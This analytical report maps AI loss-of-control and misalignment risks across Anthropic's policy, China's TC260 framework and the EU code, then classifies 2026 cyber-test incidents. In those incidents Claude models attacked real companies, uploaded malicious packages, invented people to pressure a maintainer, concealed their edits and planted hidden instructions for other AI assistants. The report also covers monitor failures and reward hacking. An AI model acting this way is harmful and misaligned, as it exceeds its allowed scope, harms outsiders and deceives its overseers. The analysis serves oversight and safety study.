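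There is also disagreement about how detailed promised safeguards should be. Anthropic found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to state what argument a developer should be able to make, and about which attackers. This is reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will need, but it is clearly less useful for a crosswalk, because an auditor can check whether a log exists but not whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it hopes outside bodies will eventually judge the arguments.

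Capability thresholds seem better suited to setting minimum security levels than to deciding when security work begins. It makes sense to forbid the release of a weapons-capable model with weak security, but less sense to wait for that capability before strengthening security, especially when the measures take years to build.

### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration," in which the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change.

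Progress has "doubled" when one year brings the gain that would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so one year would have to bring that much for progress to have doubled. An 18-fold gain would fall far short.

The evidence was close to the threshold for months. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) relays METR's calculation that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, which would make the gain in the example above about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that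 they had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and judges from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed it.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, its document on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 had reported, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a trend and the other is about a single model. Mappers can therefore no longer assume that a threshold always applies to a specific model that someone can test and secure.

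No RAND level took effect as a result. SL4 stands in the column of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan contains these items:

| Planned by Anthropic at this threshold | Purpose | Nearest security counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security | Protection against the best-resourced attackers | Work toward the higher RAND levels |
| "Eyes on everything": logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Detecting suspicious insiders, human or AI | Audit review, insider threat programme |
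| Systematic alignment assessments, including study of the model's inner workings | Finding out how the model tends to behave | None |
| Internal tests that find more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do | Preventing misuse | Penetration testing |
| Risk reports with outside review | Letting others check the reasoning | Independent assessment |

Some of this work began before the announcement. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the jailbreak goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programmes for its biological weapons filters.

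Anthropic makes a stricter commitment for cases where it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors looks hard to meet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

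In the same passage, Amodei announces that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He presents the delay as voluntary and does not tie it to the threshold. A security team could check the improvements in weight security against the controls in SP 800-53, but it would need a different kind of evidence for alignment.

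## Loss of control in China's framework and the EU code of practice

AI companies decide for themselves what to promise about models that might escape human control, but two official documents also list this risk separately. China's AI Safety Governance Framework links it to emergency controls such as off switches. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess it before releasing a model. If a model copies out its own weights, the code also requires them to report this as a cybersecurity breach within five days of finding out.

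### The last of 26 risks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is non-binding guidance. It sorts 26 risks into "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in models, data and AI systems, and "application" risks, which come from how people use AI. The last entry, "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", covers AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans".

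China's framework lists uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks", beside discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It puts model theft, poisoned data and backdoors in the first group, and AI-assisted hacking under "cyberspace risks". All of these are *anquan* risks, because the Chinese word means both safety and security. But a security team that reads only the technical sections would miss uncontrollable AI.

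TC260 ends the document with a crosswalk of its own, a table that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures:

| Risk | Where it sits | Technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, or tampering with it | Models and algorithms | Secure development standards |
| Poisoned or improper training data | Data | Five measures, including filtering out wrong or biased data |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks | Cyberspace | Protection of the model against tampering while it runs |
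| AI becoming uncontrollable | Ethics | Emergency controls in key sectors |

TC260 lists at least one countermeasure for each of its 26 risks, so coverage is 100% if a single countermeasure is enough to count a risk as covered. Some of the pairs are hard to explain. TC260 pairs the criminal use of AI to write malicious code with protecting models from tampering, which does little to stop criminals from using an intact model. It also links errors by self-driving cars and diagnostic systems to a measure for tracing the end use of AI, which is meant to keep people from using AI to make weapons.

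The measure for uncontrollable AI applies to systems in "key sectors", such as government, critical infrastructure and public health. For example, a power company would need a way to respond quickly if the AI agent balancing its grid stopped following commands. But the measure doesn't cover a model that copies itself during training at an AI company, because the model is not yet in use in a key sector. In 2024, TC260 did not specify what the emergency controls should do or how to detect the problem in time.

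The framework also contains useful advice that the table does not link to this risk. Outside the table, TC260 advises developers to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" for value and ethical risks. It also advises users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. The table includes emergency drills, but TC260 links them to backdoors, computing infrastructure and supply chains.

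The MIT repository places TC260's entry under subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict, and codes it as an intentional act by AI after deployment. PromptRiskDB's *Ethical Risks (Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future)* lists no attack techniques for this risk and therefore no mitigations, not even TC260's single countermeasure.

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Version 2.0, from September 2025, has a third group of "derivative" risks for AI's wider effects on society and the environment (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Uncontrollable AI is now in this group, along with job losses and the demand for electricity and water. The new entry, which Jiang (2025) quotes in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, adds a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence as a possible cause.

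The move takes the entry even further from the security risks, but TC260 gave the subject more weight elsewhere. It made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles and added an appendix that calls for human control systems at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the main countermeasure is "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

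That is much more specific than "emergency management". An auditor can check whether the button exists, who may press it and when somebody last tested it. In electrical engineering, a circuit breaker trips automatically when the current exceeds a limit, while a person has to press a button. For an AI agent, somebody has to choose what trips the breaker, such as how much money the agent spends or how many files it copies, and a scheming agent could stay below that limit.

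Neither mechanism can stop a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. This matters in China, where many developers publish their models' weights. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open weights. They find its proposed countermeasure unsatisfying, which is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from such models.

Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to a system's use, intelligence and scale. The intelligence factor resembles a capability threshold, because an agent that becomes more capable could move to a higher risk level even if its job stays the same.

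The phrase "loss of control" is a trap for anyone who maps the framework by searching for words, because two of the entries that use it have nothing to do with alignment:

| Version | What people lose control of | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A system in a field such as finance or traffic | Improper use or an outside attack |
| 2025 | Knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Extremists or terrorists who exploit AI |
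| 2024 and 2025 | AI in general | The AI's own pursuit of resources and power |

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no AI-specific definition of "loss of control" in Chinese literature. In general usage, the term can mean that a thing no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. The first row of the table is closer to the first meaning and the third row to the second.

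### Version 3.0 and the path to binding rules

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, with updated risk categories and countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle on preventing loss of control and adds a 14-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. In the preface, TC260 describes self-improving AI as a trend that has already appeared, whereas two years earlier the title of the entry placed uncontrollable AI "in the future". TC260 also calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress exceed what people can predict and control.

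The English text of version 3.0 translates the Chinese term for the third group of risks as "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the countermeasures. A mapper who worked from the English headings might conclude that secondary risks have no countermeasures.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 of the framework as a "toolbox" that prepared for detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Labelling had an advantage because the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive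 content. Sheehan and Singer consider it unclear how the Communist Party ranks the nearly 30 risks in version 2.0, so a binding standard for circuit breakers is far from certain.

### The EU's definition

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models who choose to sign it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the nine-month drafting, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

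The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists possible causes, several of which TC260 treats as the risk itself:

| | TC260 (2024) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI attempts to take control from people | People can no longer reliably direct, change or stop a model |
| Misalignment | Not mentioned | Possible cause |
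| Deception | Not mentioned | Possible cause |
| Self-copying | Part of the risk | Possible cause |
| Self-awareness | Part of the risk | Not mentioned, though "self-reasoning" is a possible cause |

In a set theory mapping, the two entries would intersect, because each clearly covers a case that the other does not. TC260's wording covers an AI system that tries to take control and fails, while the EU's covers a model that improves itself until its developers can no longer correct it, without trying to escape them.

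"Self-reasoning" is also easier to test than self-awareness, which has no agreed test. It includes a model's ability to detect when someone is evaluating it, which researchers can measure by mixing tests with ordinary tasks.

The code separates what a model can do, such as evade oversight, from what it tends to do, such as resist changes to its goals. Its glossary's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. This is an explicit counterpart to scheming, which most security documents lack. The code does not name reward hacking, although "misalignment with human intent" is broad enough to include it.

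### What a developer has to do

A signatory cannot drop loss of control from its assessment by arguing that the risk is irrelevant to its model. It has to go through these steps:

| Step | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Describe how people could lose control of this model |
| Tests | Use state-of-the-art methods on both abilities and tendencies, and minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers |
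| Estimate | Judge the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words |
| Decision | Compare the model with measurable risk tiers, and leave a safety margin |
| Monitoring | Keep gathering evidence after release, and give outside evaluators access to the model and its written reasoning |

Outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding and may have to withdraw a model already on sale. The assessment also covers models in development, so it applies to a self-copying model in a laboratory, which TC260's 2024 measure does not cover.

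The entry therefore leads to real work, but developers keep a lot of discretion because they set their own tiers and decide what is acceptable. They must define the tiers by a model's abilities but can leave out its tendencies, so a developer could meet this requirement without a tier for how willing its model is to deceive.

The code is also vaguer about safeguards than about tests. None of its eight examples of safety mitigations is an off switch, although its definition of loss of control mentions shutdown. The closest examples are removing training data that could make a model's written reasoning unfaithful, and defending against a model that subverts its other safeguards. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework does name a mechanism for stopping the system.

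### Self-exfiltration as a cybersecurity breach

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | 5 days |
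| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that the model was involved or reasonably suspects that it caused the harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

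The glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to a model's weights, or their transfer, from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This single category translates an alignment concept directly into security language. It does not depend on the model's motives, so a security team that sees the weights leaving can file the report before anyone knows whether the model was scheming or following a badly written script. Serious self-exfiltration would be a subset of the reportable breach, so it passes even the strict rule for coverage.

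The definition may be too broad. "Unauthorised" describes the other actor, not the model, so read literally, the definition would include an agent that copies its own weights to a backup server because an engineer told it to. The words "serious" and "breach" presumably exclude this case, but the glossary doesn't define either word.

Other alignment failures become reportable only through their consequences:

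- A model breaks into another company's server. The five-day deadline applies if the breach is serious, because the category includes cyberattacks and does not require a human attacker.
- A model blocks its own shutdown for an hour, until staff cut the power. If it did no other harm, no deadline applies, and the event is at most a near miss.
- A model hides its activity from the staff who monitor it. Again no deadline applies, although the developer may have to revise its argument that the risk is acceptable. Under California's SB 53, such deception can be an incident in itself if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

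The first report covers the chain of events but does not need a root cause analysis, which comes later. That analysis must describe the model's inputs, the outputs that led to the incident, and the safeguards that failed. It is not explicitly required to address the model's goals, so a developer could explain how the weights got out without finding out why the model took them.

### Are these entries too speculative or too hard to audit?

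NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves out risks that NIST considered speculative. By contrast, signatories to the EU code accept the precautionary principle, particularly for risks they can't fully assess because of poor data, and agree to consider where current trends in AI development are leading.

Chinese experts have defended TC260's entry by citing the harm a loss of control could do. Jiang cites Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wants to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory adds risks to national security and social stability. These arguments explain why a loss of control would be terrible, but not why anyone should expect one. A better defense is that assessments produce some of the missing evidence. For example, a developer that tests whether its model can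 copy itself has a result to discuss, whatever it believed beforehand.

The complaint about auditing is harder to answer. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. Two companies could see the same suspicious file transfer, and only one might report it. The AI Office can check assessments more easily than decisions about whether to report incidents, because developers must submit all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

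Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of loss of control from AI and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Clearer categories like these might help regulators set different reporting rules for a model that resists shutdown for an hour and one that escapes permanently.

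Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the AI Act, but the Act makes the underlying duties legally binding. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. TC260's framework carries no penalties, so a Chinese company that ignores its advice on circuit breakers violates no rule until a regulator or a binding standard requires them.

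## Two incidents of 2026 classified in each framework

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models attacked real outside targets during two sets of cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to. Of the frameworks covered so far, ATT&CK best describes the models' actions, because many of them match those of human intruders. It has no category for the reasons behind them, which fit better under MIT's subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict, and OWASP's "Rogue Agents".

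### What happened in Anthropic's tests

Both sets of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In each of the three incidents, the prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the filters that normally block hacking were off.

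Anthropic later found a fourth incident with the same partner, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 outside systems ran the package, and the model used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
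| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the company was real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. In September it instead named two alignment problems: recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

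### What happened in AISI's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

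In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no real-world harm from the runs, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

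AISI listed several causes: the agent's persistence, a very hard task, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of an instruction against such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. In October, AISI (2026) published a separate investigation of how alignment failures contributed.

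### The classification

The classification below is an independent interpretation, not one by Anthropic, AISI or the makers of the frameworks.

| Framework | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | What stays blank | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 7.1, goal conflict | 7.1, with 7.2 for the ability to deceive | A goal of the model's own | Cause of the harm |
| ATLAS | No good match | Prompt injection, for one part of the event | Any attack on Claude itself | Attacker, in that part |
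| ATT&CK | Supply chain compromise, use of stolen accounts, attacks on public-facing applications | Attempted supply chain compromise, creation of accounts, impersonation | The group behind the attack | Attacker, or a tool that nobody was wielding |
| OWASP's agent list | ASI10, Rogue Agents | ASI10, Rogue Agents | An outsider who hijacked the agent | Rogue agent |
| NIST AI RMF | GOVERN 6 (third parties), MEASURE 2.6 (safety) | MAP 3.5 (oversight), MANAGE 2.4 (switching off) | The model's reasons | The system under management |
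| SP 800-53 | CM-6 (configuration settings), SC-7 (network boundaries), SA-9 (outside services) | RA-3 (risk assessment), SC-7, SI-4 (monitoring) | The model's reasons | None recorded |

ATLAS mainly catalogues attacks on AI systems, so few of its entries fit these incidents, since Claude is not the victim in any row. The exception is prompt injection, which fits well because Mythos 5 also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants in AISI's test. The assistants were the intended victims and Mythos 5 was the attacker.

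ATT&CK covers much more, since the targets were ordinary software, accounts and people. Its records distinguish groups (the people behind attacks) from software (their tools). Mythos 5 is software, but listing it as a tool would suggest that someone directed it at these targets, and neither Anthropic nor AISI did. A "campaign" record without a named group would avoid inventing a culprit, but it would look the same as a record of a human attack that investigators had not yet traced. Whoever writes the record would have to explain the difference in the notes.

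Whether ASI10 applies depends on how one reads it. Snyk's wording might exclude Mythos 5's conduct, because the model never abandoned its declared goal and Anthropic's prompts did not declare which systems were off limits. Zealynx's reading, which is based on the operator's actual intent, clearly covers both events. OWASP's supply chain entry is easy to misapply here. No compromised component caused Claude's behaviour, though the entry would suit a company that installed the malicious package in an agent.

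SP 800-53 separates the two incidents more clearly than the other frameworks do. Anthropic's was a configuration failure, because its test environment differed from its specification. AISI's was a risk assessment failure. Its internet access was set up as intended, but AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An auditor who checked only whether AISI's settings matched its plan would have found no problem with the access.

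### Coding the events in the MIT taxonomy

Both events are misalignment under subdomain 7.1, whose definition includes conduct that conflicts with ethical standards, such as inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer. The subdomain's title, which refers to AI "pursuing its own goals", does not fit either event, because Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and AISI traced the agent's actions to the task.

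The intent field needs more than one value. Opus 4.7 broke into the company it was targeting, so that harm was expected and counts as intentional. Mythos 5 deliberately uploaded a package that it expected to run on somebody's computer, but it did not know that the security company existed, so that company's loss was arguably unintentional.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, uses the same taxonomy for real incidents. It classifies them automatically, using work by Simon Mylius. Before either event became public, it had classified 988 incidents:

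| Field | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |
| Domain 7, AI system safety | 261, of which 253 are in subdomain 7.3 |

At most eight incidents were in subdomain 7.1 or any other part of domain 7 outside 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". The number may be small because most past failures were probably ordinary errors, but it also means that the automatic method had hardly any confirmed examples of misaligned conduct in its own records.

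Anthropic's tests would also be among the few incidents coded as "before deployment", which in the database means before end users have the product. AISI's test is harder to code because some partners had access to Mythos 5 by August, although the configuration AISI tested was not commercially available.

The database's version of the taxonomy has 23 subdomains, one fewer than MIT's current version. The missing subdomain covers risks from several AI systems interacting, which was a minor part of AISI's event. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how agents from different runs used a shared online repository as a message board. One agent wrote rules for the others, reminding them not to exceed their shared request limits.

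### A failure of configuration

Many security professionals would recognise both events as containment failures. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called OpenAI's Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

Good evidence supports this reading. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as planned. The models also had instructions to attack something, and realistic details are normal in such exercises, so a model has some reason to doubt that a real-looking target is real.

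Opus 4.7's behaviour fits the reading best. The model recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions about scope might have prevented most of that incident.

Even Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route when researchers inserted a line bluntly stating that a host was on the public internet and was not a replica. But in 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

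### Misaligned conduct

The other reading is based on how Mythos 5 treated the evidence it had. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the PyPI run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet and called most of the rest part of the simulation. The model was therefore not simply unable to recognise a real system.

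At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the system was real increased the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change its actions. A reminder to stay within scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

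In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on AISI's event, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the older part of a model's transcript. The researchers edited this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It attacked in 3 of 25 samples even after they added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK".

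They also built 100 other simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%.

These rates may not carry over to real systems. Astra usually stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 rarely voiced that suspicion, which makes its results easier to interpret.

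On balance, open internet access explains how Mythos 5 reached outsiders, but not why it kept going. The case for classifying the event by the model's conduct is even stronger for AISI's event, where the model also deceived people and altered the record of what it had done. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so coding both events as "deception" would overstate Anthropic's.

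### What each classification would lead a team to do

The choice of entry matters most when a team decides what to fix.

| Classification | Corrective action | What it would leave unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, configuration and boundaries | Seal the test environment and check it before each run | How the model behaves where it needs internet access |
| AI RMF | Agree on duties with testing partners, and rehearse stopping a run | Faults that came from training |
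| ATT&CK | Help the targets replace credentials, remove malicious code and detect similar attacks | The model, which could attack someone else |
| ATLAS | Protect coding assistants against hidden instructions | Almost everything else |
| OWASP's ASI10 | Restrict the agent and watch for departures from its task | Why it departed from the task |
| MIT 7.1 | Look for training that rewarded reckless persistence | The open connection |
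| MIT 7.3 | Make the model better at recognising real systems | The tendency to ignore what it recognises |

Placing Mythos 5 in the 7.3 row would be a serious mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 more often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated than less capable Claude models did. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as trouble opening an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies would get past more of these obstacles.

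Anthropic has acted on both readings. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. Outside testers must confirm that each challenge has a solution, and they must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. AISI is tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring.

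Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises contributed to the incidents. During a month-long freeze in April, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. To test the connection, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that reward hacking in training can produce such conduct, but not that it did so in these incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

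The two readings are hardest to separate for monitoring. A company could meet SI-4 with a program that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents, and they missed the PyPI upload because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The live monitors that block actions caught it reliably. A team that classified the event purely as a configuration failure could easily install an after-the-fact monitor and record the control as satisfied.
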